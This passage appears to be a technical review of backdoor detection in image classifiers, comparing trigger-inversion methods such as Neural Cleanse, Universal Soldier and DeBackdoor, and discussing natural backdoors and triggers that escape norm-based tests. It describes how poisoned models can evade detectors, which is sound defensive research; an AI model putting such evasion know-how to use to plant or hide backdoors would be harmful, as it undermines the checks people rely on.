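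The index can't work with only two classes. Qiu and colleagues proved that it is then always 0.67, whether or not the model has a backdoor. The median lies halfway between the two norms, so both are the same distance from it, and the MAD equals that distance. Dividing this distance by the MAD gives 1, and dividing again by 1.4826 gives 0.67.

The threshold of 2 is also less strict than it sounds. About 2.3% of normally distributed values lie more than two standard deviations below the median. If the norms of a clean ten-class model were normal and independent, there would be a 21% chance that at least one class fell below that threshold. Real norms can't be negative and their distribution may not be symmetric, so this is only a rough estimate.

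In Wang and colleagues' tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts had an index below 2. But in the face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the method flagged 23 classes besides the true target. If the norms were normally distributed, it would flag about 29 by chance. It flagged none in the clean version of the model, so a normal distribution doesn't describe that version's norms well.

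### What each norm finds

The choice of norm affects both which perturbation the search finds and the size it reports. For example, suppose a linear model predicts the target class once that class's score has risen by 4.5, and brightening a pixel raises the score by the change in brightness times the pixel's weight. The image is 32 by 32 black pixels, each of which can brighten by up to 1. Every weight is 0.1 in the clean model. The backdoored model is the same except that the nine pixels of a patch trigger have a weight of 1.

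| Norm | Smallest size, clean model | Smallest size, backdoored model | Reduction | Smallest change in the backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 45 | 5 | 89% | five trigger pixels, brightened by up to 1 |
| L1 | 45 | 4.5 | 90% | trigger pixels only, by 4.5 in total |
| L2 | 1.41 | 1.03 | 27% | trigger pixels by 0.235, all others by 0.0235 |
| L-infinity | 0.044 | 0.041 | 7% | every pixel by 0.041 |

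Under L1, a unit of change adds the same amount to the norm at any pixel, so the smallest perturbation concentrates on the pixels with the most effect. L0 counts only how many pixels change, so it helps to change each one as much as possible. Minimizing either norm therefore tends to produce patches. L2 squares each change, so many small changes add less to the norm than a few large ones, and each pixel changes in proportion to its weight. Under L-infinity, once one pixel has moved by 0.041, moving all the others by the same amount doesn't increase the norm, so the perturbation becomes a faint pattern over the whole image.

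The same backdoor thus cuts the smallest perturbation by 90% in one norm and by 7% in another. If the trigger were instead spread over the whole image, and the backdoor doubled every weight from 0.1 to 0.2, all four sizes would fall by about half. That would be a much larger drop in L-infinity than the patch caused, and a smaller drop in L1.

Neural Cleanse's L1 penalty favours a patch but doesn't guarantee one. A hundred pixels with a mask value of 0.1 have the same L1 norm as ten fully covered pixels, so the penalty alone doesn't favour either. Wang's code also offers an L2 penalty on the mask, which would favour the hundred faint pixels, with a norm of 1 instead of 3.16. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues add in *Universal Litmus Patterns* that an L1 penalty can reduce the number of covered pixels but can't stop them from scattering across the image.

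### A search without the mask

In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse's search ten times on a clean CIFAR-10 network and found that a large share of the mask values lay between 0 and 0.1. One such trigger changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels. When the researchers set its smallest mask values to zero one after another, the ASR began to fall quickly at about 150 pixels, so the trigger depended on many of the faint changes.

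They blame local minima created by multiplying the mask by the pattern. The formula for x′ suggests how these arise. The gradient for a pixel's pattern value is proportional to its mask value, so once the mask is close to 0, the pattern there hardly changes. The gradient for the mask is proportional to the difference between the pattern and the image. If the pattern has the wrong colour at a pixel, raising the mask there doesn't lower the loss, and while the mask is near 0, the search can barely correct the colour.

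Tao and colleagues drop the mask and optimise the change to each pixel directly. Every colour value gets two variables, p for brightening and q for darkening:

x′ = clip( x + ½(tanh(p) + 1) − ½(tanh(q) + 1) )

The formula uses pixel values from 0 to 1, and the clip keeps the result in that range. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends, so each of the two terms goes from 0 (no change) to 1 (the largest possible change). At p = −3, the brightening term is only 0.0025. A penalty sums similar tanh terms over the pixels, using the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. The search adjusts the penalty's weight according to the ASR.

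The flat ends make it easy for a pixel to stay at no change or at the full change, and the slope between them still lets it move from one to the other. A single tanh covering both brightening and darkening would be flat at the two extremes but steepest at zero, where most pixels should stay.

A second difference matters for comparisons with universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs). This search adds the same vector to every image and then clips the result, whereas Neural Cleanse's pattern replaces pixels. The search finds a targeted UAP that changes few pixels.

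On ImageNet, Tao and colleagues compared four searches on a clean network. Each search used 50 images of one class and tried to make the network classify them as another. The table gives averages over eight pairs of classes.

| Search | Changed pixels (of 50,176) | ASR on new images | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | 578 | 62% | 4 |
| Neural Cleanse | 26,473 | 42% | 9 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, adapted | 1,605 | 1% | 968 |
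| UAP, L-infinity budget of 8/255 | 50,174 | 6% | 22 |

The UAP changed practically every pixel, as the linear example suggests. The Carlini-Wagner attack removes the least important pixels after each round and can't restore any that it removed by mistake in earlier rounds.

The new search needed about 46 times fewer pixels than Neural Cleanse and still had a higher ASR. The pixel count exaggerates the difference, because Neural Cleanse minimises the sum of the mask values, and faint changes add little to that sum. In a fairer comparison on CIFAR-10, the researchers removed the faintest parts of Neural Cleanse's triggers until both methods changed the same number of pixels. Averaged over all pairs of classes, Neural Cleanse's ASR fell from 65.5% to 39.8%, compared with 78.2% for the new search.

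The ImageNet figures also show that a bound can depend heavily on the search images. Both inversion methods had to reach an ASR of 90% on their 50 search images, but the triggers they found averaged only 42% and 62% on new images of the same class. These triggers are too weak to give upper bounds at 90% ASR for the whole class.

Tao and colleagues measured the average trigger size for a clean network that classifies house numbers. They got 55.1 with Neural Cleanse and 32.8 with their own search. The model was the same, so the 40% difference comes only from the search and shows how loose a bound can be.

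A better search helps detect backdoors only if it shrinks the target class's trigger more than those of the other classes. It did so for WaNet, whose trigger warps the image. Tao and colleagues computed the anomaly index for the four models that WaNet's creators published.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Faces (CelebA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 1.51 | 1.74 | 1.61 | 1.03 |
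| Tao and colleagues | 3.15 | 2.25 | 2.59 | 3.04 |

The new search puts all four backdoored models above the detection threshold of 2, whereas Neural Cleanse passes them as clean. Tao and colleagues found that the models had learned simple features such as curly lines alongside the warp, so a small pattern could trigger the backdoor. The comparison includes no clean models, so it doesn't show whether the new search would also raise more false alarms. Using the new search in an existing detector with nearly 90% accuracy raised its accuracy by 2 percentage points on 300 clean and backdoored models from the NIST challenge.

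### Probe images in place of a norm

Kolouri and colleagues train a small set of probe images, called litmus patterns, and judge a model by the class scores it gives them, without searching for the smallest perturbation. Ten probes and ten classes give 100 scores per model. A simple classifier uses these scores to estimate the probability that the model has a backdoor.

Both the probes and the classifier come from training on hundreds of models that Kolouri and colleagues know to be clean or backdoored. If fₙ is the n-th model, cₙ its correct label (clean or backdoored), z₁ to z_M the probes and h the classifier, the training minimises

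Σₙ L( h( fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M) ), cₙ ) + λ·Σₘ R(zₘ)

L is the classification loss, and R penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the probes smooth. Gradients pass through the fixed models to the probes' pixels. After training, testing a new model takes one pass per probe, about 20 milliseconds in total for a traffic-sign model.

The researchers trained roughly 1,000 to 2,000 models for each combination of dataset and architecture, about half of them with a backdoor that sent one source class to one target class. The test models had different triggers from the training models. With ten optimised probes, the AUROC was 1.00 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 0.90 and 0.96 for two kinds of traffic-sign network, and 0.92 on Tiny ImageNet. When random noise images replaced the probes and the classifier was trained in the same way, the AUROC was 0.86 on MNIST but no more than 0.59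 on the other datasets, so optimisation was needed on every dataset except MNIST.

Kolouri and colleagues also report an AUROC of only 0.59 on CIFAR-10 for a baseline that they label "Neural-Cleanse". Unlike the original, this baseline assumes that the trigger's size is known, omits the mask norm, and scores each model by the loss of the most successful pair of source and target classes. Its poor result is therefore not evidence against the mask norm or the anomaly index.

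The probes depend on the models used to train them. Probes trained on models with 7 by 7 triggers had an AUROC of 0.83 on models with 5 by 5 triggers, and the reverse gave 0.80. The probes still worked on other architectures, though less well. An attacker with full access to the probes and the classifier could train a backdoored model to pass the test.

Kolouri and colleagues think each probe becomes a collage of many possible triggers, to which a backdoored model responds strongly. This makes the probes useful for detection, but they don't measure the size of a perturbation. A probe is a complete input, not a change added to an image, so the model's response to it doesn't show how near the target class is or in which direction it lies.

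### The highest success rate at a given size

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) fixes the trigger's type, such as a patch, blended pattern or warp, and its maximum size, then searches for the trigger with the highest success rate. Neural Cleanse instead looks for the smallest mask that reaches a fixed success rate.

The ASR itself is awkward to optimise, because a slight improvement in a trigger often doesn't change any image's predicted class. Popovic and colleagues replace it with a smoothed version. For each image, δ is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class, so it is positive when the attack succeeds. The smoothed ASR is the average over images of

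1 / (1 + e^(−λδ))

Here λ controls the smoothing and is unrelated to the penalty weight in Neural Cleanse. For very large λ, the formula gives 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, which is the ordinary ASR. Popovic and colleagues recommend λ = 0.6. Since δ lies between −1 and 1, the formula as printed can only produce values between 0.35 and 0.65 at that setting. Their reported values go up to 99.9%, so they presumably rescaled the result or used another setting.

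The search uses simulated annealing, which needs the model's output probabilities but not its gradients. It starts from a random trigger and makes one random change at a time, for instance to a patch's position, shape or colours. It keeps every improvement and occasionally accepts a worse trigger, which helps it leave local minima, but it does this less and less often as the search goes on. In theory it finds the best trigger if it runs long enough, but the experiments used at most 10,000 steps. The success rate it finds is therefore a lower bound on the highest possible rate, and as with Neural Cleanse, a poor search makes a backdoored model look clean.

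DeBackdoor flags a model if the success rate exceeds 95% for any class. It doesn't compare classes, so it can also handle all-to-all backdoors, in which many classes have small triggers and none stands out. It searches for these backdoors using images from one source class at a time.

With a search over warps, the average success rate for all-to-one WaNet models was at least 99.8% on each of three datasets, compared with 29% to 48% for clean models. The 95% threshold for flagging a model worked less well for LIRA, an attack that generates faint noise for each image. All-to-one LIRA models averaged 75.0% on CIFAR-10 and 93.4% on traffic signs. Popovic and colleagues still report an AUROC of 1.00 for them, because every backdoored model scored higher than every clean one. A lower threshold would have separated the two groups, but someone inspecting a single model wouldn't know where to set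 it.

The maximum patch size in the search still matters. On MNIST, Popovic and colleagues allowed patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels in 28 by 28 images. A patch that large can redraw the digit, and the success rate approached 100% even on clean models. The AUROC for patch triggers was 0.9 on MNIST, compared with 1.0 on the other datasets.

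## How much smaller the perturbation is in backdoored models

Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know the target class and the trigger, so they can measure the size of the perturbation that trigger inversion finds for that class. They can compare it with the size of the trigger, of the perturbations found for the model's other classes, or of those found in a clean model. Most papers make only one or two of these comparisons.

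### Neural Cleanse's six models

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six backdoored models. They backdoored four themselves with a BadNets trigger, a white square covering about 1% to 2% of the image. The other two were face-recognition models from the creators of the TrojanNN attack, one with a square trigger and one with a watermark, each covering 7% of the image. The table compares the L1 norm of each trigger's mask with that of the mask Neural Cleanse recovered.

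| Model | Classes | Image size | Trigger | Recovered mask | Recovered / trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 28 × 28 | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 32 × 32 | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 55 × 47 | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 224 × 224 | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 224 × 224 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
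| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 224 × 224 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

The recovered mask was smaller than the trigger in all six models, and the recovered triggers worked just as well. Each had an attack success rate (ASR) above 97.5%, compared with above 97.0% for the originals. The three smallest triggers had few pixels to remove, but the larger ones contained many that the models didn't need. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may not learn a trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the penalty on the mask then removes redundant pixels. They describe both Trojan masks as at least ten times smaller than their triggers, which is true of the square, but the watermark's mask was only about six times smaller.

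The comparison with other classes is less precise, because the paper shows their norms only in a box plot. In each backdoored model, the target class's norm was well below the smallest norm of any other class. For the clean counterparts, the paper gives the anomaly index but not the norms, so we can't tell how large a perturbation the future target class needed before anyone planted the trigger. An index below 2 means only that no class in a clean model stood out from the rest.

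The gap also shrinks as the trigger grows. On traffic signs, Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 pixels, and the recovered mask grew with it. Beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image, the target class's norm was no longer distinguishable from the others. The limit was 18% of the image for MNIST and 39% for YouTube Face. They argue that the limits differ because each clean class needs a larger perturbation when there are more classes. That can't be the whole explanation, since the traffic sign dataset has more than four times as many classes as MNIST but almost the same limit.

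Target classes can have smaller norms than clean classes even when the detector misses them. Wang and colleagues also gave each of several traffic-sign classes its own trigger. Once more than 8 of the 43 classes had one, the anomaly index no longer identified them reliably, because small norms had become too common to be outliers. Yet in the run whose norms they plotted, every target class still had a smaller norm than every clean class.

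### Starting the search from a universal perturbation

*Universal Soldier* (2023) makes the comparison with clean models directly. Its premise is that universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) are smaller in backdoored models because they can use the trigger's shortcut. The method examines each class in two stages:

1. Build a targeted UAP from 300 images, stopping when it sends 60% of them to the class.
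2. Use this UAP as the starting point for a mask and a pattern, and optimise both. The loss combines the classification loss for the class with the L1 norm of the mask and a similarity term that favours changed images resembling the originals.

An outlier test then identifies any class with an abnormally small mask, as in Neural Cleanse. The main difference is that Neural Cleanse starts from a random mask and pattern, which may lead the search into a poor local minimum. Here, the second stage starts from a UAP that already moves 60% of the images.

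The researchers trained 50 clean CIFAR-10 models and 50 for each of two backdoor conditions. They searched each model for a trigger with three methods: their own, Neural Cleanse, and TABOR, a variant of Neural Cleanse that adds penalties for triggers that are too large or contain redundant noise. The mean L1 norm of the masks was 49 to 55 for clean models and 9 to 12 for backdoored ones, roughly four to six times smaller. The new method detected 98 of the 100 backdoored models, and the two older ones detected 93 and 92.

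In one backdoored model, the perturbation for the target class had a norm of 4.49, while those for the other classes averaged 53.76. That average is within the range of means for clean models. The backdoor in this model seems to have made the target class much easier to reach and left the others about as hard to reach as in a clean model.

Each model had its own random seed, so the clean and backdoored models were not matched in pairs. But with 50 models in each condition, most of the random variation between training runs should average out, so chance is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference that appears with three searches.

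The results for a ten-class subset of ImageNet support a narrower conclusion because the table of norms for that dataset has no row for clean models. It can show that the target class needs a smaller mask than other classes of the same model, but not that planting the backdoor made the mask smaller.

*Universal Soldier*'s largest advantage over the older searches came with image-specific triggers. It detected all 15 models with such a trigger, while Neural Cleanse and TABOR detected none. The mean norms were 0.13 for *Universal Soldier*, 1.8 for TABOR and 0.0 for Neural Cleanse, but they are hard to interpret as trigger sizes. A mask with a norm of exactly 0 leaves every image unchanged, so it can't be a working trigger, and even 0.13 is only about an eighth of one fully covered pixel. Neural Cleanse may have detected nothing because its masks shrank to almost nothing for every class, leaving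 no outlier. These results support using a UAP as the starting point for detection, but they provide little evidence of how much an image-specific backdoor reduces the perturbation needed.

The paper's closing tally of 157 detections among 160 backdoored models matches its tables only without the row for Latent Backdoor, an attack that ties the trigger to a network's internal features. With that row, the total is 171 of 175, and the detection rate falls slightly, from 98.1% to 97.7%.

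A larger problem when comparing norms is that they depend on the search method. For the same clean traffic-sign models, *Universal Soldier* reports a mean norm of 39.8 with its own method and 181.17 with Neural Cleanse. This 4.6-fold difference is about as large as the gap between clean and backdoored models on CIFAR-10, so a norm from one search can't serve as the clean baseline for a norm from another.

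### Are the universal perturbations themselves smaller?

The norms in *Universal Soldier* measure the masks after the second stage, which is designed to shrink them, not the UAPs that the first stage produced. The CIFAR-10 results therefore support the claim that backdoored models have smaller working masks, but separate evidence is needed to show that their UAPs are smaller.

A patch trigger can greatly reduce the size of the smallest perturbation in L1 while barely changing it in L-infinity, as in the earlier linear example. A search that spreads its changes over the whole image could therefore miss most of the reduction that an L1 penalty finds. The second stage of *Universal Soldier* might be finding a small perturbation that the original UAP did not contain.

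*Cassandra*, a detector based on untargeted UAPs, provides a more direct test. Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020) proposed that, for a given fooling rate, a backdoored model needs a perturbation with a smaller L1 norm than a clean model does. In the journal version, Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) tracked the norm and the fooling rate while the perturbations grew. In a handful of randomly chosen models, neither quantity alone clearly separated the backdoored models from the clean ones. Dividing the norm by the fooling rate did, within a few iterations. They call this ratio the attack difficulty:

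γ = ‖v‖₁ / η

Attack difficulty is ‖v‖₁/η, where v is the perturbation and η is its fooling rate. A perturbation with an L1 norm of 300 that fools 60% of images has an attack difficulty of 500. If the search continues until the norm is 400 and the fooling rate is 80%, the difficulty is still 500. The norm is larger because the search stopped later, so it doesn't show that the model is more robust.

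A perturbation's success rate rarely grows in proportion to its size. The blended noise trigger described earlier had an ASR of 1.83% at a strength of 0.1, 53.74% at 0.2 and 97.43% at 0.5. The size of its change is proportional to the strength, so dividing strength by ASR gives a comparable ratio, which is 5.5, 0.37 and 0.51 at the three strengths. The ratio at the lowest strength is almost 15 times the ratio at the middle one, even though the model and the trigger pattern are the same. Dividing by the success rate is useful when two searches stop at slightly different rates, but it can't replace stopping them at the same rate.

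The results for larger sets of models were also less clear than those for the handful. When Zhang and colleagues plotted norm against fooling rate for the models in the first round of the NIST challenge, the clean and backdoored groups overlapped substantially. Their detector therefore also uses the perturbation's spatial pattern, and is trained on models already labelled clean or backdoored. The 2020 version tested 200 models from an earlier NIST set. The detector was 85.0% accurate using the patterns alone and 92.5% accurate when it also used attack difficulty, so perturbation size did add useful information.

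Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which the attack difficulty identifies the target class but the L1 norm does not. They used the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the sign of the loss gradient. With a fixed step size, nearly every pixel changes by the same amount whichever class the attack aims for, so the L1 norms must be almost equal and any difference between classes has to appear in the success rate. This is a good reason to divide by the success rate for that attack, but it is not evidence against the norm in Neural Cleanse, which minimises the mask separately for each class.

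*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) instead fixes the perturbation size and compares success rates, using backdoored models that had been through a defence meant to remove the backdoor. Universal perturbations with the same norm bound succeeded much more often on these models than on clean ones, although they had some effect on clean models too. They rarely achieved high success rates under small bounds, and with a large enough bound they approached 100% on all the defended models, in both L2 and L-infinity, so the comparison is most informative at intermediate bounds. The higher success rate on defended models supports the idea that the shortcut also helps ordinary universal perturbations, but the defences had altered these models, so the size of the gap may not carry over to models with an untouched backdoor.

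### How well the gap holds up in later tests

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the tests of Neural Cleanse and TABOR on CIFAR-10. They used 20 models for each combination of attack and network architecture (ResNet-18, VGG-16 or DenseNet-121). Some of them also wrote *Universal Soldier*, so the replication isn't fully independent. Each row of the table combines the three architectures and shows how many of the 60 models the methods flagged as backdoored.

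| Models | Neural Cleanse | TABOR |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 0 |
| BadNets (patch) | 56 | 56 |
| Blended | 59 | 59 |
| WaNet (warp) | 34 | 27 |
| BPP (fewer colour levels) | 9 | 11 |
| Input-Aware (image-specific) | 0 | 0 |

These are detections rather than norms, so they show whether a class stood out but not by how much. The gap was reliable for patches. The result for blended triggers is more surprising, because a trigger that covers the whole image gives only a loose upper bound on the mask's size. The search must have found much smaller masks that still worked, perhaps because the models responded to part of the blended pattern. This is also evidence against the suggestion that blending creates no shortcut, which was made to explain why a map-based detector missed the blended trigger.

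There were no false alarms among the clean models. The earlier estimate based on a normal distribution implies about 13 among 60 models, so it was much too pessimistic here. Three newer detectors, which search a network's internal features, flagged between 9 and 20 of the same clean models and found fewer of the BadNets models, between 46 and 53 of 60. An input-space search has an advantage when the trigger is a small set of pixels.

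These results conflict with those of Qiu and colleagues, who found that Neural Cleanse usually failed on simple patch triggers. Their triggers covered 3.5% of the image, which is not unusually large, since Wang and colleagues could detect triggers several times that size on traffic signs. However, their networks and training differed. *BAN* tested 20 models per condition instead of one, so it gives a better estimate of how often the search succeeds, but only for CIFAR-10 and these three architectures.

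Detection can depend heavily on architecture, even within one study. Neural Cleanse detected nine of the 49 BPP models, all of them VGG-16 networks. On the two NIST model sets, where half the models were clean, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracies of 67.5% and 74.0% for Neural Cleanse, compared with 50% for guessing. The smaller set had only five classes, which leaves very few norms from which to estimate a typical value.

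Warping triggers may be harder to detect because perturbations between clean classes can also be small. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) estimates a separate perturbation for each pair of source and target classes. With WaNet, the estimated sizes were small for both backdoor and clean pairs, although their anomaly scores still differed. This makes a small perturbation into the target class less unusual, which is consistent with an intermediate detection rate like the 34 of 60 in *BAN*.

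### What a matched comparison needs

Measuring how much a planted trigger shrinks the perturbation requires pairs of models that differ only in the poisoning, with the same architecture, underlying training images, training schedule and random seed. Sharing a seed gives both models the same initial weights and, if the training sets are the same size, the same image order, but the weights start to diverge after the first poisoned batch. Many pairs with different seeds are still necessary to separate the effect of the trigger from the variation between runs.

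The comparison should also follow the same class in both models. Suppose the search returns these hypothetical norms:

| | Clean model | Backdoored model | Backdoored / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future target class | 30 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Average of the other classes | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |

In the backdoored model, the target class needs a perturbation 78% smaller than the average for the other classes. This comparison overstates the effect of the trigger because the target class was already easier to reach in the clean model. From the clean model to the backdoored one, the perturbation norm for the target class fell by 67%. The norm for the other classes also fell by 10%, perhaps because poisoning made the whole model slightly less robust. After accounting for this general change, the norm for the target class fell by 63%, since 0.33 divided by 0.90 is about 0.37. Varying the target class across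 model pairs would help show whether the effect depends on which class the attacker chooses.

The baseline also matters because a perturbation can reach the target class in a way unrelated to the trigger, as *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) points out. If an equally small perturbation reaches that class in the clean counterpart, a small norm in the backdoored model isn't evidence that the trigger is responsible.

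Both searches must use the same norm and stop at the same ASR. A targeted UAP that stops at 60%, as in the first stage of *Universal Soldier*, is much easier to find than a mask that has to reach 99%. The ASR should also match on new images. If one model's perturbation drops to 80% on those images and the other's stays at 99%, their norms are for different levels of success.

The source classes have to match too when comparing perturbation sizes. In an example from *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, the trigger that sent images of class 0 to class 1 had an L0 norm of 3.02, and the one for images of class 8 had a norm of 7.95. These norms are fractional because the search allows partly covered pixels. A single trigger that worked on both classes needed a norm of 27.18, more than twice the sum of the separate norms. Small perturbations for different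 source classes need not share a direction, so the perturbation for one pair of classes can be far smaller than a universal one.

Even with all of this held constant, the search might fail more often in one model than in the other. Running it from several starting points and keeping the smallest successful result reduces that risk. In the backdoored model, comparing the result with the planted trigger can also expose a failed search. Starting one search in each model from the trigger would test that direction equally in both.

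The CIFAR-10 experiment in *Universal Soldier* comes closest to this design, with 50 models in each condition and the same three searches run on all of them. It doesn't use paired seeds or compare the same class before and after poisoning, and it doesn't report the size of the UAPs before the second stage. Recording the UAP norm at the end of the first stage, at equal ASR and for the same class in both models, would test the paper's claim about UAPs directly.

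## When perturbation size misleads

An unusually small universal perturbation is good evidence of a backdoor only if backdoored models nearly always have one and clean models rarely do. But some clean models have universal perturbations as small as planted triggers, and some backdoors leave no small perturbation that a search can find.

### Small triggers in clean models

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched for natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models from public collections. Forty were image classifiers, half trained on ImageNet and half on CIFAR-10. The rest were 14 text models and two models that analyse program code. They found 315 natural backdoors in total, with at least one in every model.

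The researchers count a change as a natural backdoor if it makes the model misclassify most inputs but a person would still recognise their original class. A program can't check what a person would recognise, so the researchers required each natural trigger to be no larger than a published backdoor trigger of the same type. They sorted the image triggers into four classes, each with its own measure of size.

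For each of the 20 CIFAR-10 models, the researchers tried five or six target classes and reported the highest attack success rate (ASR). The table averages these rates over the models.

| Class | Measure of size | Average ASR by trigger type |
|---|---|---|
| I | number of changed pixels (L0) | composite 99.95%, patch 88.31%, moving patch 83.58%, image-specific 57.73% |
| II | L2 norm of the pixel changes | faint encoded pattern 95.53%, warp 31.50% |
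| III | largest pixel change (L-infinity) | blended 86.39%, reflection 79.72%, stripes 68.65% |
| IV | L2 distance between internal features | changed style 89.78%, colour filter 67.99% |

These figures include test images that already belong to the target class, so a trigger with no effect would score about 10%. Tao and colleagues conclude from the low figure for warps that WaNet has no natural counterpart. Composite triggers replace half the image with half of a picture from another class, so their near-perfect figure is not evidence of a small perturbation.

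Natural patches can be very small, however. A natural patch covering 0.9% of the image (about 22 by 22 pixels out of 224 by 224) made a VGG16 network trained on ImageNet classify 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images as the target class. The researchers compared it with a planted trigger covering 4.6% of the image, and they argue that natural backdoors can be easier to exploit than planted ones. But they had optimised the natural patch to be small, and used the planted trigger as the attacker had chosen it. A small part of a planted trigger may be enough to activate the backdoor, as Wang and colleagues' face-recognition tests showed.

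The success rates differ too. Neural Cleanse accepts a mask only if it works on at least 99% of the search images, while the best natural patch on any of the 20 CIFAR-10 models had an attack success rate of 95.54%. A natural patch that had to reach 99% would probably be larger.

Even a very small natural trigger doesn't necessarily cause a false alarm, because Neural Cleanse compares mask sizes across the classes of a single model. In the clean CIFAR-10 models in *Universal Soldier*, the masks Neural Cleanse found had a mean norm of about 52, or 5% of the 1,024 pixels. The planted ImageNet trigger covered roughly the same share of the image, so some of these masks might count as natural backdoors. Yet Neural Cleanse flagged none of the 50 models, because no class had a much smaller mask than the others.

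Natural backdoors affect the anomaly index when only some classes have them, as these variations on the earlier ten-class example show.

| Model | Mask norms of its ten classes | Index of the smallest | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 9, 48, 50, 51, 52, 53, 54, 55, 57, 60 | 11.7 | yes |
| Clean, one natural backdoor | 22, 48, 50, 51, 52, 53, 54, 55, 57, 60 | 8.2 | yes, wrongly |
| Backdoored, three natural backdoors in other classes | 9, 12, 14, 18, 40, 50, 52, 55, 57, 60 | 1.8 | no |

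A single natural backdoor makes a clean model look backdoored, but several can hide a planted backdoor by spreading out the perturbation norms. In the third model, the median absolute deviation is 13.5 instead of 2.5, so a norm of 9 is no longer an outlier.

Tao and colleagues also ran existing detectors on the downloaded models. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors, and DualTanh, the mask-free search described earlier, found 65. These are counts of working triggers, not of models an outlier test would flag, so they don't give a false-alarm rate.

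Flagging a natural backdoor is a false alarm if the test is meant to detect whether an attacker tampered with the training, but correct if it is meant to detect whether a small sticker can control the model. Tao and colleagues take the second view and describe natural backdoors as just as dangerous as planted ones.

### Class features that act as triggers

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the training data. Models trained on the same images may learn the same simple features of a class, and a pattern containing those features can push other images towards that class. To check this, they built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once and tested them on five others with different architectures. Most triggers had an ASR above 70% on the new networks. They also retrained a ResNet-18 with various settings. A smaller batch size cut the ASRs by around 20%,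 but the ASRs remained at about 50% or more.

The triggers carried over to other architectures and training settings, so the data are the most likely common cause. But this is an argument by elimination, since all the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and the researchers didn't vary the dataset.

In *Pick your Poison*, for example, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 class that nobody had poisoned and found a trigger with a near-perfect success rate. The trigger resembled an airplane, and the model classified images carrying it as airplanes. They found a similar case on ImageNet.

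Neural Cleanse compares the norms of the patterns it finds for each class, so a high success rate for a clean class is not in itself a failure. The airplane pattern would cause a false alarm only if it were much smaller than the patterns for the other classes. Lukas and Kerschbaum are more concerned about missed backdoors. Many unrelated patterns can fool the model, so even for the true target class, the search may stop at one of them and never find the smaller trigger.

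*Universal Soldier* examined this competition between class features and triggers in a deliberately simple case. The researchers trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on MNIST and planted a BadNets trigger targeting class 1. They then ran their search for all ten classes without the usual penalty on the mask's size, so it could find the most powerful features possible, though the loss still rewarded similarity to the original image. The recovered patterns showed features of the digits for the nine clean classes and the trigger for class 1.

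The researchers conclude that either the trigger or the target class's own features can lead a backdoored model to that class, and that the trigger is stronger on simple data. They argue that on larger datasets, some classes may have features strong enough to produce perturbations about as small as a trigger. The MNIST experiment doesn't test this claim about larger datasets. The researchers used only one model and judged the patterns by eye, and without the size penalty they couldn't show how small a class feature can be.

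The earlier linear example shows how the claim could be true. In that example, the planted trigger cut the smallest L1 norm from 45 to 4.5. Suppose instead that an ordinary feature of the class gives five pixels a weight of 0.9. Brightening those five pixels fully raises the score by 4.5, the amount required, so the norm is 5 without any backdoor. If several classes have features like this, a target class with a norm of 4.5 barely stands out.

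Norm tests have flagged clean models mainly when those models classify traffic signs. *Universal Soldier* reports that each of its three searches flagged two or three of 15 clean traffic-sign models, and both of the clean models that Neural Cleanse flagged in tests by Qiu and colleagues were also traffic-sign networks. A sign's bold shapes and colours may well be strong class features, but having more classes also makes a false alarm more likely. By the same rough estimate as before, the chance that a clean model has at least one class below the threshold rises from 21% with ten classes to 63% with 43. These results therefore don't show that class features caused the false alarms.

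### Backdoors with no unusually small perturbation

The shortcut argument assumes that one fixed trigger, small in the chosen norm, sends images of every other class to one target class. Many backdoors don't fit this description.

With a large trigger, the upper bound on the smallest perturbation still holds but may be too loose to be useful. Lukas and Kerschbaum cite natural-looking reflections, which change an image's appearance only slightly but have a large L1 norm. Neural Cleanse can then miss the backdoor even if it reconstructs the trigger correctly. But a large trigger doesn't always prevent detection, as the results for blended triggers in *BAN* showed.

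The bound does not hold for image-specific triggers. If each image needs its own pattern, no single trigger sends all of them to the target class, so a small universal perturbation need not exist. The model may still happen to learn something simpler that works on every image, as the published WaNet models did. But Input-Aware training discourages this, and Neural Cleanse missed every Input-Aware model in *BAN*.

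When a trigger works only on certain source classes, a universal search is looking for the wrong thing. Any perturbation that sends images of all classes to the target t also does so for each class s separately, so at the same success rate for each class

δ(all→t) ≥ max δ(s→t), over all source classes s other than t

If the trigger opens a shortcut from only one class, δ(s→t) is small for that class, but the other classes still need perturbations of ordinary size. The universal perturbation must be at least as large as the largest of these. Qiu and colleagues describe source-specific backdoors as a challenge for most defences, including Neural Cleanse.

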